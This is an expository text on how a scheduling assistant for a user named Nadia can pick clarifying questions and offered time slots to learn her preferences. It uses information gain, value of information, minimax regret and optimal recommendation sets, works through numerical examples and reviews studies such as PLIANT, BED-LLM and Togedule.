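Several earlier methods for language models left out the subtraction, on the assumption that what a person wants fully determines her answer. The question whose answer is hardest to predict then always looks best. Choudhury and colleagues use a guessing game to show the problem. The program must identify a famous man, and "Is he European?" and "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" both have unpredictable answers, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.89 bits in their illustration. But someone who knew the man's identity could easily answer the first question and would still be guessing about the second. After the subtraction, the gains are 0.80 and 0.01 bits.

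### Information that changes no booking

Expected information gain doesn't depend on what the assistant will do with the answer. Suppose Nadia needs an hour with a client, and the only free times are Friday at 16:00 and the following Monday. Monday would normally be 5 points worse for her because of the delay. But there is a 10% chance that she collects a child on Fridays, in which case Friday would be 20 points worse than Monday. The assistant also doesn't know which of two video services she prefers. It considers each equally likely, but the client has already chosen the service.

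If she answers truthfully, the question about video services yields a full bit but changes no booking. The question about Fridays yields only 0.47 bits. Without it, the assistant would book Friday, because the expected loss there is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, compared with 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for Monday. Asking avoids that loss, so the question is worth 2 points. An assistant choosing by information gain would therefore ask about video services, while one choosing by value of information would ask about Fridays. If missing the pick-up were 40 points worse instead of 20, the Friday question would be worth 4 points but still yield 0.47 bits.

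The assistant can partly fix this by counting only information about which slot is best, rather than about Nadia's tastes in general. The question about video services then scores zero. But this measure still doesn't account for how much better one slot is than another. If two slots are equally likely to be best, the entropy is 1 bit even when they differ by only a tenth of a point.

Used this way, information gain can do better than estimating value only one question ahead. In the earlier example, Wednesday at noon would work only if Nadia agreed both to leave a seminar early and to work through lunch, and asking about either one alone had no value. But the seminar question yields 0.31 bits of information about whether Wednesday would work, so the assistant has a reason to ask it. If she refuses to leave early, the lunch question yields no information and the assistant drops it.

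Information gain is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which decisions the answer will affect. To calculate the value of learning a lasting preference, a newly installed assistant would need to forecast Nadia's meetings months ahead. It could more easily ask about the least certain part of its preference model, provided that part affects bookings.

### Asking where models disagree

An assistant that doesn't estimate probabilities can fit several preference models to the data it already has and ask the user about cases where their predictions differ. Machine-learning researchers call this query by committee.

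Two models explain Nadia's earlier choice of Thursday over Tuesday equally well. She may put her colleagues first, or she may want a time that nobody hates. An assistant using these two models as a committee would ask her to compare Thursday with the third slot, which suits her colleagues very well but her badly, because only the first model predicts that she would choose it.

With a larger committee of models, the assistant would choose the question that splits them most evenly. This is the same as choosing the question with the least predictable answer, so it can waste questions on topics where the user's answers are close to random. Expected information gain corrects for this by discounting disagreement on questions whose answers the individual models can't predict confidently.

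The members of a committee can also all make the same wrong prediction, for example when each is a weighted sum and the preference depends on who can come. And their predictions may differ most about Sunday evenings, when Nadia never has meetings.

### Limiting the worst possible loss

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, developed a rule that needs no probabilities and does take the stakes into account. The assistant keeps only a lowest and a highest possible utility for each option. For each slot x, it works out the most the user could lose if it booked that slot when another would have been better:

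maximum regret of x = largest possible value of u(x′) − u(x)

Here x′ is any other slot the assistant could book, and u is any set of utilities that fits what the user has told it so far. The assistant chooses the slot with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose Wednesday at noon becomes free as well as Nadia's two original slots:

| Slot | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
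| Tuesday 9:00 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Wednesday 12:00 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Thursday 16:00 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Tuesday is the safest choice. At worst, it would be worth 5 points when Wednesday would have been worth 10. If a 5-point loss is too much to risk, the assistant should ask a question that reduces the possible loss.

In Boutilier and colleagues' "current solution" strategy, the assistant looks at the safest option and the rival that produces its maximum regret. It picks the one whose utility has the wider range and asks whether that utility is above the midpoint of its range. Here it asks Nadia whether Wednesday is worth more than 5. If she says no, Tuesday's maximum regret falls to 3. If she says yes, Wednesday becomes the safest choice, with a maximum regret of 4. The equivalent question about Thursday would leave the smallest maximum regret at 5 or 4.5, depending on her answer. The assistant keeps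 asking until the remaining regret no longer justifies another question.

People don't think about whether Wednesday at noon is worth more than 5, so Boutilier and colleagues suggest putting such questions as a gamble. The assistant would ask whether Nadia would rather have Wednesday for certain or toss a coin between the best and worst slots she can imagine. Decision analysts routinely ask such questions, but they would seem strange coming from a calendar. The assistant could instead ask her to choose between Tuesday and Wednesday, and either answer would reduce the maximum regret to 3. Boutilier and colleagues expected comparisons like this to work well, but tested only the questions about bounds.

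Their largest test involved choosing a rental car from about 62 billion combinations of features, with simulated users who always answered accurately. The current-solution strategy reduced the smallest maximum regret from about 18% of the best achievable utility to below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In a house-buying test with 48 million combinations, this regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Nobody would answer that many questions about a meeting, though a calendar request involves far fewer options.

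One strategy asked about whichever utility had the widest range anywhere in the model. Although it has a mathematical guarantee on how fast regret must fall, it did poorly on rental cars because it asked about combinations that no company offered. A calendar assistant would make the same mistake if it asked how Nadia feels about Friday afternoons in a week when nobody is free on Friday. The more successful strategy took 83 seconds to compute each question, but stopping the calculation after five seconds made no noticeable difference to the questions.

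The usual objection to minimax regret is that it is too cautious. This table applies three of the rules to the client meeting, taking each question alone and assuming truthful answers:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Information | Expected loss averted | Maximum regret averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she prefer the first video service? | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Does she collect a child on Fridays? | 10% | 0.47 bits | 2 | 5 |
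| The same question, if a pick-up is very unlikely | 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.02 | 5 |

An assistant that minimised maximum regret and couldn't ask Nadia anything would postpone the meeting to Monday, because she could then lose at most 5 points instead of 20. It would postpone even if the chance of a pick-up were one in a thousand. Almost any slot could conceivably cause a serious clash, so an assistant that applied this rule literally would always have another question to ask.

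Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable probabilities are hard to get, while bounds are easier to obtain and maintain. A choice that is good on average, they add, is "cold comfort" to someone when it turns out badly for them. They also argue that the caution matters less when the assistant can ask questions, because a few answers shrink the worst case. Their argument seems right for a company buying equipment. For everyday meetings, where mistakes are mostly small and rough probabilities are available, the value of information seems the better default, with worst-case reasoning kept for bookings that Nadia couldn't undo.

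If Nadia mistakenly says that Wednesday is worth less than 5, the assistant lowers the upper bound and never raises it again. An assistant that treats her answers as 90% reliable can recover from the same mistake. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that such tools will need to handle the errors people typically make.

### The form of the question

An assistant can ask about Friday afternoon in several ways. The effort ratings in this table are rough judgements.

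| Form | Example | Effort | Most it can yield | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Do you collect a child on Fridays?" | Very low | 1 bit | Misses every other reason to avoid Friday |
| Comparison | "Friday at 16:00 or Monday at 9:00?" | Low | 1 bit | Leaves the reason for the choice unclear |
| Rating | "How well does Friday at 16:00 suit you, from 1 to 10?" | Moderate | 3.3 bits | The same number means different things on different days |
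| Rule | "Should I keep Fridays free after 15:30?" | Moderate | 1 bit, reused for many bookings | A "yes" may have unstated exceptions |
| Open | "Is there anything I should know about Friday afternoons?" | High | No fixed limit | The assistant may misread the reply |

Ratings are less useful in practice than they look in the table. Ten equally likely ratings carry 3.3 bits, but noise removes about 1.6 of them if Nadia's rating is equally likely to be right, one too high or one too low. Boutilier and colleagues note that people are typically better at comparing outcomes than at assessing numbers. Labels on the scale probably help. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the prompt for a comparison system instructs a language model to offer levels such as "1=brief overview, 3=moderate, 5=very detailed". A calendar could use "1 = only in an emergency" and "5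 = any week".

Open questions have an advantage that the selection rules can't measure. An assistant calculates information or value only over the possibilities it has already listed. If it has never considered that Nadia might collect a child, a question about the school run scores zero under every rule. Nadia can still mention the school run in reply to an open question, but the assistant can't list the possible replies in advance, so it can't calculate what the question is worth. Choudhury and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to simplify the calculation. Adding "something else" to the choices would keep the calculation mostly simple and still let Nadia mention her son.

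The best form for a question also depends on the person. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents with simulated users who accept different kinds of questions. Some answer only A/B/C questions, some want context and explanation, some want all the questions in one message, and some want no questions. An assistant could learn this about Nadia early and with little effort, since it affects every later question.

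### Choosing questions under a bother budget

In *iPLEASE*, the system Le and colleagues built around their table of ratings, the assistant can bother the user only a fixed amount, so it must choose which cells of the table to ask about. It aims to minimize its average error on the cells it never asks about.

The system begins with a kind of setup survey, picking some cells at random and finding the least demanding set of questions that covers them. It then works out how much more it can ask. Fleming's bother formula isn't a simple sum, so the system converts the limit on bother into a limit on total effort, pessimistically assuming that no question's effect fades. For a middling user, a bother limit of 500 allows about 179 units of effort, and a limit of 19,000 about 528.

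Next, the program scores each question by the cells it would fill. If a row already has k filled cells, its score is proportional to:

1 / (1 + e^−(k−1))

An empty row scores 0.27. The first entry raises the score to 0.50 and the second to 0.73, but the fifth adds only 0.03. Columns are scored the same way. A question's score is the total increase across the rows and columns it affects, so the program favours questions about the parts of the table with the fewest entries.

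Le and colleagues tried two ways of using these scores. The one-shot version scores every question once and picks the set with the highest total that fits the effort limit. If ten questions ask about the same empty row, it scores each as if it were the first. The greedy version picks the highest-scoring question that fits within the remaining effort, asks it, rescores the rest and repeats until it reaches the limit. It compares scores without dividing by effort, so it can choose a long question that adds only slightly more than a short one.

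Finally, the program fills in the cells it didn't ask about. This step, called matrix completion, assumes that the rows are combinations of a few underlying patterns. Suppose Nadia rates three time slots 2, 4 and 8 for project meetings, and rates the first and third slots 1 and 4 for interviews. The simplest complete table makes the interview row half the project row, so the missing rating is 2. For larger tables, the program looks for the completed table that matches every known rating and has the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few patterns account for most of the table.

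The main test used tables with 55 rows and 24 columns and a list of 1,790 possible questions. Le and colleagues compared both versions with random questions and with two committee methods, which asked about the cells where two completion programs disagreed most. On randomly generated tables, the greedy version consistently had the lowest error and random questions had the highest. The one-shot version and the committee methods fell in between, with no significant differences. Results on data from a real house were broadly similar, with errors up to 50% smaller.

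The greedy version's scores depend only on which cells are full, not on what the user said, so the program could write out all its questions before she answered any. This simple rule beat the committees, which suggests that spreading questions evenly matters a lot when the assistant plans to fill the gaps by copying patterns. The committees may also have done poorly because a committee of two gives only a crude measure of disagreement.

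The tables were also close to ideal for this method. To make a table with five patterns, the researchers generated five rows and drew all 55 of the table's rows from them, so each row had about ten exact copies. They built the smart-home table in the same way, using electricity records from nine devices in one house rather than anyone's stated preferences. Nadia's ratings for different kinds of meeting would match each other much less closely.

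No live users took part. The program also filled 150 cells, about 11% of the table, before it began selecting questions. With only 100 filled, one of the rival completion programs became very slow or failed, and filling many more would have left little of the smallest budget for chosen questions. Few people would rate 150 combinations of meeting and time before their assistant started choosing what to ask, though existing calendar entries could supply rough guesses for some of the ratings. Le and colleagues measured errors in the table, not in the schedules built from it, so they couldn't tell whether the better questions led to better bookings.

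### Questions written by language models

iPLEASE had to choose from a list that someone had prepared. In 2023, Generative Active Task Elicitation, or GATE, let language models write the questions instead. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a framework in which models talk with users in free-form language to infer what they want. A later method, STaR-GATE, trained models to ask better clarifying questions. The 2025 paper trains its own questioner, which begins with broad topics and moves on to details. For Nadia, that might mean asking how she likes her week to look before asking about Friday. But the training conversations had this order built in, so the result doesn't show that starting broadly is best.

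Models write a good single question more reliably than a good series, because they often fail to adapt to earlier answers. BED-LLM tries to fix this without retraining the model. At each turn, the model proposes a varied set of hypotheses about the user, and the program discards any that conflict with her earlier answers. The model then writes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each remaining hypothesis. The program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the one with the highest.

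Choudhury and colleagues tested this on 20 Questions, with another copy of a language model, or a different model, giving the answers. Each category had 100 targets. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, an older model:

| How the program chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons first, then writes one | 62% | 63% | 49% |
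| Model picks from the candidate list | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| The same, without discarding hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows that the formula's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the beliefs it is applied to. When the program kept hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out, it did worse on animals and things than a model that asked the first question it generated. Likewise, an assistant that calculates information gain correctly but doesn't keep track of Nadia's refusal of Fridays would keep asking about Fridays. The third row suggests that a model can't reliably pick the most informative question by reading a list of candidates, even when the list includes good ones.

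In a second test, the program asked up to five questions about a simulated user's taste in films and then recommended ten. Choosing questions by expected information gain led to better-rated recommendations than letting the model ask directly, but the improvement was smaller than in the animal guessing game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer gave no improvement, as one would expect when people can't always answer clearly. Many questions about when people like to meet are of this kind. The model that simulated the user also rated the films, so we can't tell from this test whether real viewers would have been happier with the recommendations.

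Another option is to train a model to ask informative questions, which avoids repeating the calculation at every turn. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor another AI agent as it handled customer-service requests and to step in with a question when information was missing. The training program had access to the customer's true goal and rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the probability the model assigned to that goal. It gave no reward for staying silent.

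This differs from expected information gain, which counts any increase in certainty, even about the wrong thing. Suppose Nadia prefers mornings. If she says so, the assistant's belief that she does rises from 70% to 95%, and a reward of this type would be log₂(0.95/0.7), or about 0.45. If she says "afternoons" by mistake, the belief falls to 21% and the reward is about −1.8, even though the assistant is slightly more certain than before.

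The trained questioner asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%. A larger, untrained model asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the rate slightly, to 23.0%. The gain is modest, and part of the test had only 50 airline tasks, where a difference of a few points is one or two tasks. But at least one agent had little room to improve. It succeeded in 18% of tasks even when it received the customer's full intent at the start, and in 17.8% with the trained questioner.

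The choice of reward mattered more on unfamiliar tasks. Deng and colleagues trained the questioner only on retail requests. A version rewarded by another language model for the quality of its questions did equally well on retail requests, at 18.3%. On airline requests it scored only 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the version trained with the information reward. They also had to make the simulated customers less forthcoming, because if a customer revealed everything in reply to a vague question, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask a good one.

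Rewards from a judge can still work well. *SpeakRL* (2025) used them to raise a model's success rate from 26% to 46% on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44%. The details missing from such dialogues tend to be standard ones, such as a date or the number of guests. A judge can probably recognise a sensible question about these without information about what the user wants, but it has much less basis for assessing questions about lasting preferences.

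Other recent methods vary the information reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a separate reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous. *RPS* (2026) trains a model to choose among different prompts for its next question and rewards it for getting closer to information the user holds back. That goal is a concern for calendar assistants because Nadia may have good reasons for not explaining a medical appointment, and a reward for information does not account for them.

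Models may also favour some topics over others before any training of this kind. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how a model's own preferences about what to find out shape a series of questions, and notes that other people may value different information. When an assistant chooses from questions the model has written, even a good selection rule can't pick one that the model left out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for instance, prompt the model for the one question that would best reveal the user's preferences and only then calculate whether it is worth asking. A designer could instead prompt for questions whose answers would change the booking.

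Training a calendar assistant with Deng and colleagues' method would require the true goal behind each request, which live users don't supply. The nearest substitute is the meeting's final slot, after any corrections. The program could reward each question by how much its answer raised the probability of that slot, so the question about video services would get no reward. But if Nadia accepted a bad slot to avoid troubling her colleagues, the program would reward the questions that led to it.

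## Learning from the time slots the assistant offers

A list of free slots is already a query, because when Nadia clicks on one, the assistant can learn from how it compares with the slots she passed over. If the assistant was going to leave the choice to her anyway, learning from her click doesn't bother her any further.

SRI's researchers wanted PTIME to learn from the schedules users picked from its list. In *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent*, Berry, Conley and colleagues (2006) listed unobtrusive learning among the challenges of deploying the system. PTIME decided which schedules to list, so it also controlled what it could learn from a click. Berry and colleagues thought a good list should include the most desirable schedule, offer different kinds of choices, and help the program learn. These aims can conflict because the list has only a few places.

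### How PLIANT learned from a click

PTIME's first preference learner was PLIANT, which Melinda Gervasio and colleagues introduced in 2005. It ranked candidate schedules by a weighted sum of features such as the day of the week, the start time and how fragmented the calendar would become.

PLIANT learned the weights by treating the chosen schedule as better than each of the others it showed. Suppose it shows Nadia four slots: Tuesday at 9:00, Tuesday at 15:00, Thursday at 10:00 and Friday at 14:00. If she picks Tuesday at 9:00, her click gives three comparisons. A click on one of ten slots would give only nine of the 45 possible comparisons, because it doesn't show how she would rank the nine slots she passed over.

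A support vector machine then turned the comparisons into weights. In its ranking form, this method looks for weights under which every chosen schedule beats each rejected one by a clear margin:

w · (x_chosen − x_rejected) ≥ 1

Here x is the list of a schedule's features and w is the list of weights. Many sets of weights usually satisfy the comparisons, and the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. If some comparisons conflict, it allows violations but penalizes them.

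Suppose the only features are the day and whether the slot is in the morning or the afternoon. The smallest weights that fit Nadia's click are +0.5 for Tuesday and for mornings, −0.5 for Thursday and for afternoons, and 0 for Friday. Friday stays at 0 because the other two comparisons already put Tuesday at 9:00 far enough ahead of Friday at 14:00. The program therefore learned nothing from the Friday slot, which took up a quarter of the list. The model would now rank Friday mornings above Thursday mornings, with no evidence that Nadia likes Fridays. Friday at 9:00 would have been a better choice, because it differs from the winner only in the day.

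Gervasio and colleagues compared several strategies for choosing the schedules to display. PLIANT could learn a user's preferences under various conditions, but the strategies made different trade-offs between learning and immediate usefulness. A list of the slots a program rates highest probably contains something acceptable, but those slots tend to resemble each other, so a click reveals only a fine distinction. A more varied list can reveal a lot, but most of its slots may be ones the user would never take. SRI's informal studies found that users had little patience with bad suggestions, which were most likely at the beginning, when the program had the most to learn.

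### Matching the list to the free slots

In 2007, Weber and Pollack proposed choosing a strategy for each request based on the entropy of the available options. When the options differed widely, their program displayed a varied selection to learn broad preferences. When the options were similar, it switched to a strategy suited to finer distinctions.

Suppose Nadia has eight free slots, two each on Tuesday morning, Tuesday afternoon, Thursday morning and Thursday afternoon. If the slots are sorted into these four groups, the entropy is 2 bits, and the program should show her one slot from each group. If seven of the eight are on Tuesday morning and one is on Thursday afternoon, the entropy is 0.54 bits. The program might then show her 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 on Tuesday and learn how early she is willing to meet.

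Weber and Pollack reported a better balance between learning efficiency and user satisfaction than with any fixed strategy they tried. But entropy here measures how varied the free slots are, whereas the entropy used to choose questions measures how uncertain the assistant is about the user. A week with highly varied slots has high entropy even if the assistant already knows that Nadia likes mornings.

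Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. When Berry and colleagues moved PTIME from PLIANT's weighted sum to the Choquet integral, they kept the same learning technique by treating each term of the new formula as a separate feature. They then blended the learned weights with those inferred from the user's setup answers:

score = α × (score from stated weights) + (1 − α) × (score from learned weights)

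The value of α falls as the user makes more choices. Suppose Nadia's stated weights give Tuesday a score of 0.55 and Thursday 0.50, while her learned weights give them 0.45 and 0.60. Tuesday stays ahead only while α is above 0.75.

Newer methods such as REVOIR assign probabilities to many possible preferences instead of keeping one set of weights. Assistants built on language models often rely on written notes or past choices included in the prompt. Developers still use learning from comparisons elsewhere, training language models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses.

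### Judging the list as a whole

With a belief, an assistant can calculate what a whole list is worth. Suppose it is 60% sure that Nadia is a morning type and gives a 40% chance to her being a late type. Three slots are free:

| Slot | Morning type | Late type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Tuesday 9:00 | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B: Wednesday 9:00 | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| C: Thursday 16:00 | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |

Suppose the list has room for two slots and the assistant offers A and B, which have the highest averages. Both types prefer A to B, so Nadia will pick A whichever type she is, and the assistant learns nothing from her click. Her expected utility is 6.8, the same as if the assistant had booked A without showing her anything.

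Offering A and C works much better. A morning type picks A and gets 10, and a late type picks C and gets 9, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. The assistant also learns her type from the click. C has the lowest average of the three slots, but it belongs on the list because it suits late types, for whom A is a bad choice.

The value of a list S is therefore:

V(S) = Σ P(t) × max u_t(x)

The sum is over user types t, and the maximum is over the slots x on the list. Rating slots one at a time does not capture this, because the value of adding a slot depends on which slots are already on the list.

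### When the best list is also the best question

In this example, the most useful list is also the most informative. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier proved in 2010 that the best list to recommend is also optimal as a question. When the list is a recommendation, the user gets the slot she picks. When it is a question, the assistant uses her pick to update its estimate of her preferences, and may then book any free slot, including one that wasn't on the list.

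The list of B and C shows how the proof works. It's worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.0 as a recommendation but 9.6 as a question, because if Nadia picks B, the assistant learns that she is a morning type and can book A instead. The proof replaces each slot on the list with the one the assistant would book after she picked it. Here B becomes A and C stays, and recommending the new list is worth at least as much as asking about the old one. The same replacement works for any list, so no question can be worth more than the best recommendation. A list is also always worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, because the assistant can book the slot she picked.

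The result saves a lot of computing. With 40 free slots and room for three, there are 9,880 possible lists. A slot adds no more value to a list than it would have added to a shorter version of that list. An assistant can therefore start with the best single slot, add whichever slot raises V(S) most, and repeat. This takes 117 evaluations, and if no utilities are negative, the list will be worth at least 63% of the best possible value. In Nadia's case, the assistant would start with A and then add C, which raises the value by 2.8, rather than B, which adds nothing.

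The theorem assumes that the assistant's probabilities are right, that the two lists are the same length, that the assistant is free to combine any of the slots, and that the user picks the slot that is truly best for her. It covers only the answer's benefit to the next booking from the same set of slots, not anything the assistant might learn for next month.

Viappiani and Boutilier also considered users who make mistakes. The result still holds if Nadia picks the wrong slot at a fixed rate, whatever slots are on the list. With a 10% error rate, A and C are worth about 8.8 as a recommendation, compared with 6.7 for A and B. A click on A now raises the assistant's belief that she is a morning type from 60% to 93%, rather than to 100%.

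Real users are more likely to pick the worse of two slots when the slots are almost equally good. The best recommendation may then not be the best question, because replacing one slot with another can make the choice harder. But the possible loss is small, since picking the worse of two similar slots does little harm. Suppose a user picks the better slot 73% of the time when two slots differ by 1 point and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Under the standard formula for such errors, the list of two slots that would be best for an error-free user is within about 0.28 points of the best question.

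This removes part of the conflict that Gervasio and colleagues found, because some of it came from judging schedules one at a time, which fills a list with near-copies. The conflict remains when the assistant tries to learn lasting preferences, or when a click doesn't show which slot the user likes best.

### Reading too much into a click

People often take the first acceptable slot they see. Berry and colleagues suspected this of the people who tested PTIME, who usually found an acceptable schedule among the first three. This habit limits what the assistant can conclude from a click. If Nadia reads all ten slots and clicks the third, her click gives nine comparisons. If she stops reading at the third, it gives only two, because she never considered the seven below. A program like PLIANT would still record nine comparisons.

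Thorsten Joachims, who developed the ranking method that PLIANT used, allowed for this when he applied it to web searches in 2002. He counted a clicked result as better than the unclicked ones above it, but drew no conclusion about those below. A scheduling assistant could do the same, but it would learn nothing about her ranking from a click on the top slot. As it got better at putting a good slot first, it would learn less from her clicks.

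Position can also affect people who read the whole list. When Joachims and colleagues swapped the top two results of some web searches, people still tended to click whichever was on top. Calendars normally list times in chronological order, so someone who always clicks the top slot will seem to prefer early meetings.

Suppose Nadia takes the top slot without thinking 20% of the time and otherwise chooses carefully. If A is above C and she clicks A, the assistant should raise its belief that she is a morning type to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%. An assistant that ignored position would be certain that she is one. To estimate how much position affects her choices, the assistant could occasionally swap two slots it considers equally good and see whether her clicks follow the slot or the position.

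The assistant also learns nothing directly about slots it never shows. After Nadia's single click in the PLIANT example, Thursday had a weight of −0.5. If the program then shows only its highest-rated slots, Thursdays will rarely appear, and she will have few chances to correct the weight by choosing one. The mistake can last for years, and every click on a Tuesday will seem to confirm it.

PTIME let users reject the whole list and revise their request. But Berry and colleagues point out that a user might do this because none of the options is satisfactory or because seeing them has given her a new idea. An assistant can reduce the problem by occasionally including a slot whose value is uncertain. The slot should have a realistic chance of being her favourite, such as a Thursday morning with only one bad result so far, rather than one she has refused ten times.

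### Adapting the list to a group

When several people have to agree on a time, an assistant can use the early answers to shorten the list for everyone else. *Togedule* (Song, Ashktorab and Malone, 2025) describes a tool that does this. Ordinary polls and shared calendars show everyone the same options, even times that most people have already ruled out. In a small preliminary study, participants coped with long lists by guessing which times mattered, and one said, "I just checked the ones that seem popular."

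Togedule first finds the times that suit the most respondents so far and those that suit the next-largest number. It gives these counts to GPT-4, which rates from 1 to 4 how many options the next person should see. At 4, she sees the full calendar. At 3, the program leaves out days or times that look hopeless. At 2, she gets a short poll of both groups of times, and at 1, a poll of only the most popular times. For example, GPT-4 chose the full calendar when one person in a group of ten had replied, and the short poll when five had replied and eight good times remained. People who see a poll can still ask for more options.

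Song and colleagues tested Togedule with 48 attendees, in groups of six or ten, who marked their availability based on invented calendars. Each person did this with Togedule, with a basic shared calendar and with written messages. Attendees reported less mental load with Togedule than with messages alone. In their introduction, Song and colleagues claim the same advantage over the shared calendar, but their detailed results don't support it (p = 0.170). Attendees took an average of 236 seconds with Togedule, 244 with messages and 256 with the calendar, and these differences weren't significant either. Of the 48 attendees, 23 preferred Togedule, 17 the calendar and 8 messages.

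In a separate experiment, 18 organisers used the collected answers to choose meeting times. Independent raters rated 72% of the decisions made with Togedule as good, compared with 61% for messages and 22% for the calendar. Only the difference from the calendar was significant. The organisers' version of Togedule also let them set each attendee's priority and suggested several meeting times, so these results don't show that shortening the list led to better decisions.

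The evidence for adaptive lists is therefore mixed, and the answers they collect are harder to learn from. About 69% of attendees said they tried to choose popular times when using Togedule. If Nadia ticks Tuesday because four colleagues already have, her tick is weak evidence that she likes Tuesdays. An unticked slot is also ambiguous. One participant in the preliminary study left out times that might have worked, to emphasise the ones that suited them best. People who reply later may also see fewer options.

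Togedule doesn't learn anyone's preferences from one meeting to the next; Song and colleagues leave that to future work. They warn that such learning could expose people's habits and regular commitments, and say users should be able to review, change or delete what the system has learned. An assistant that did learn from group polls should give most weight to answers people gave before seeing anyone else's.

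### Is it fair to show a weak slot in order to learn?

Adding C to Nadia's list is easy to justify because it has a 40% chance of being the slot she wants, and she can ignore it if it isn't. The choice is harder when the list that would teach the assistant the most is worse for her today.

Suppose Wednesday at 11:00 is worth 9 points to both morning and late types. Tuesday at 9:00 is worth 8 to a morning type and 3 to a late type, and Thursday at 16:00 is worth 3 to a morning type and 8 to a late type. If the assistant offers Wednesday, Nadia will pick it, and the assistant will learn nothing about her type. If it offers only the other two, she gets a slot worth 8, and her choice reveals her type. She loses 1 point now, but if knowing her type would improve each of the next ten meetings by 0.5 points, she gains 5 points later.

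The assistant could get the same information by showing all three slots and asking whether she generally prefers mornings. If that question lowers her utility by 3 points, as in an earlier example, asking leaves her 2 points better off overall, while hiding Wednesday leaves her 4 points better off. A program that only maximised her utility would hide the slot.

This is easier to defend than an experiment on customers for a company's benefit, because Nadia is the one who benefits. But she will reasonably assume that a list of suggested times includes the best ones, and she can't object to a trade she doesn't know about. Her colleagues may also get a worse time and gain nothing from what the assistant learns. The calculation also leaves out the chance that she notices Wednesday was free all along and starts checking every list against her calendar, which is the work she wanted to hand over.

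Adding a weak slot is less serious than hiding a good one, but it can still do harm if the user tends to click the first thing she sees. The assistant can put the slot last and label it, for example as "a time I'm less sure about". The label may make her less likely to choose the slot, so the assistant should treat a refusal as weaker evidence that the time doesn't suit her.

The fairest approach is probably to ask the user once, during setup, whether the assistant may sometimes include a time it is unsure about. Even if she agrees, the assistant shouldn't hide better times to include these. If she says no, it can still learn from lists of its best guesses, but more slowly.

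## How much a small number of answers can settle

Suppose Nadia's preferences never change and she answers every question sincerely. Even then, an assistant could learn little from a few answers unless it also made assumptions about her. Real users are harder to learn from, because their preferences shift and a question can even create a new one.

### Counting the possibilities

One yes/no answer can divide the possibilities into two groups, two answers into four, and n answers into at most 2ⁿ. If there are more possibilities than that, at least two of them lead to the same answers, and the assistant can't tell them apart, whichever questions it asks.

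Twelve slots can be ranked in 12! = 479,001,600 ways. A question like "Tuesday or Thursday?" yields at most one bit, so the assistant needs at least 29 answers to learn Nadia's full ranking, since 2²⁸ is about 268 million and 2²⁹ about 537 million. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies the same argument to questions of this kind.

Mistakes nearly double the number of answers needed. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, it carries at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about whether it was a mistake. The full ranking takes 28.8 bits, and 28.8 / 0.53 is about 54.3, so the assistant needs at least 55 answers to be almost sure of the ranking. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that mistakes are independent of each other.

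An assistant rarely needs the full ranking. Four answers could be enough to find Nadia's favourite among the twelve slots if the assistant can ask questions like "Is it one of these six?" If it can only ask her to compare two slots at a time, it would need eleven answers, because each comparison eliminates one slot. If she clicks on her favourite in a list of all twelve, one query is enough. But next week's slots will be different, and the assistant can't use this week's favourite to predict which of them she will prefer unless it assumes some connection between the two.

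### What assumed structure contributes

Jamieson and Nowak assume that the options have known positions in a space, and that each person prefers options closer to their own ideal point. For a calendar, the simplest such space is a line representing the time of day. Nadia has one ideal time and likes a slot less the further it is from that time. If she prefers 9:00 over 14:00, her ideal time must be before 11:30, the midpoint.

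Twelve slots make 66 pairs. If no two pairs share a midpoint, the 66 midpoints divide the day into 67 stretches, and every ideal time within a stretch gives the same ranking. So only 67 of the 479 million rankings are possible, and an assistant that always asks about the middle of the remaining stretches will find the right ranking in at most seven questions. If the slots differ in two ways, such as time of day and day of the week, Jamieson and Nowak's formula gives 1,992 possible rankings, and telling them apart takes at least 11 answers.

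These savings depend on choosing the questions well. To place Nadia in a stretch between two midpoints, the assistant has to ask about both. If it picks half of the 66 comparisons at random, it has only about a 25% chance of including both.

A stronger assumption reduces the number of questions further. If every user is one of eight types, and each question splits the remaining types in half, three error-free answers are enough to identify a user's type. Nadia's answers supplied 3 of the 28.8 bits in the full ranking, and the assumption supplied the other 25.8.

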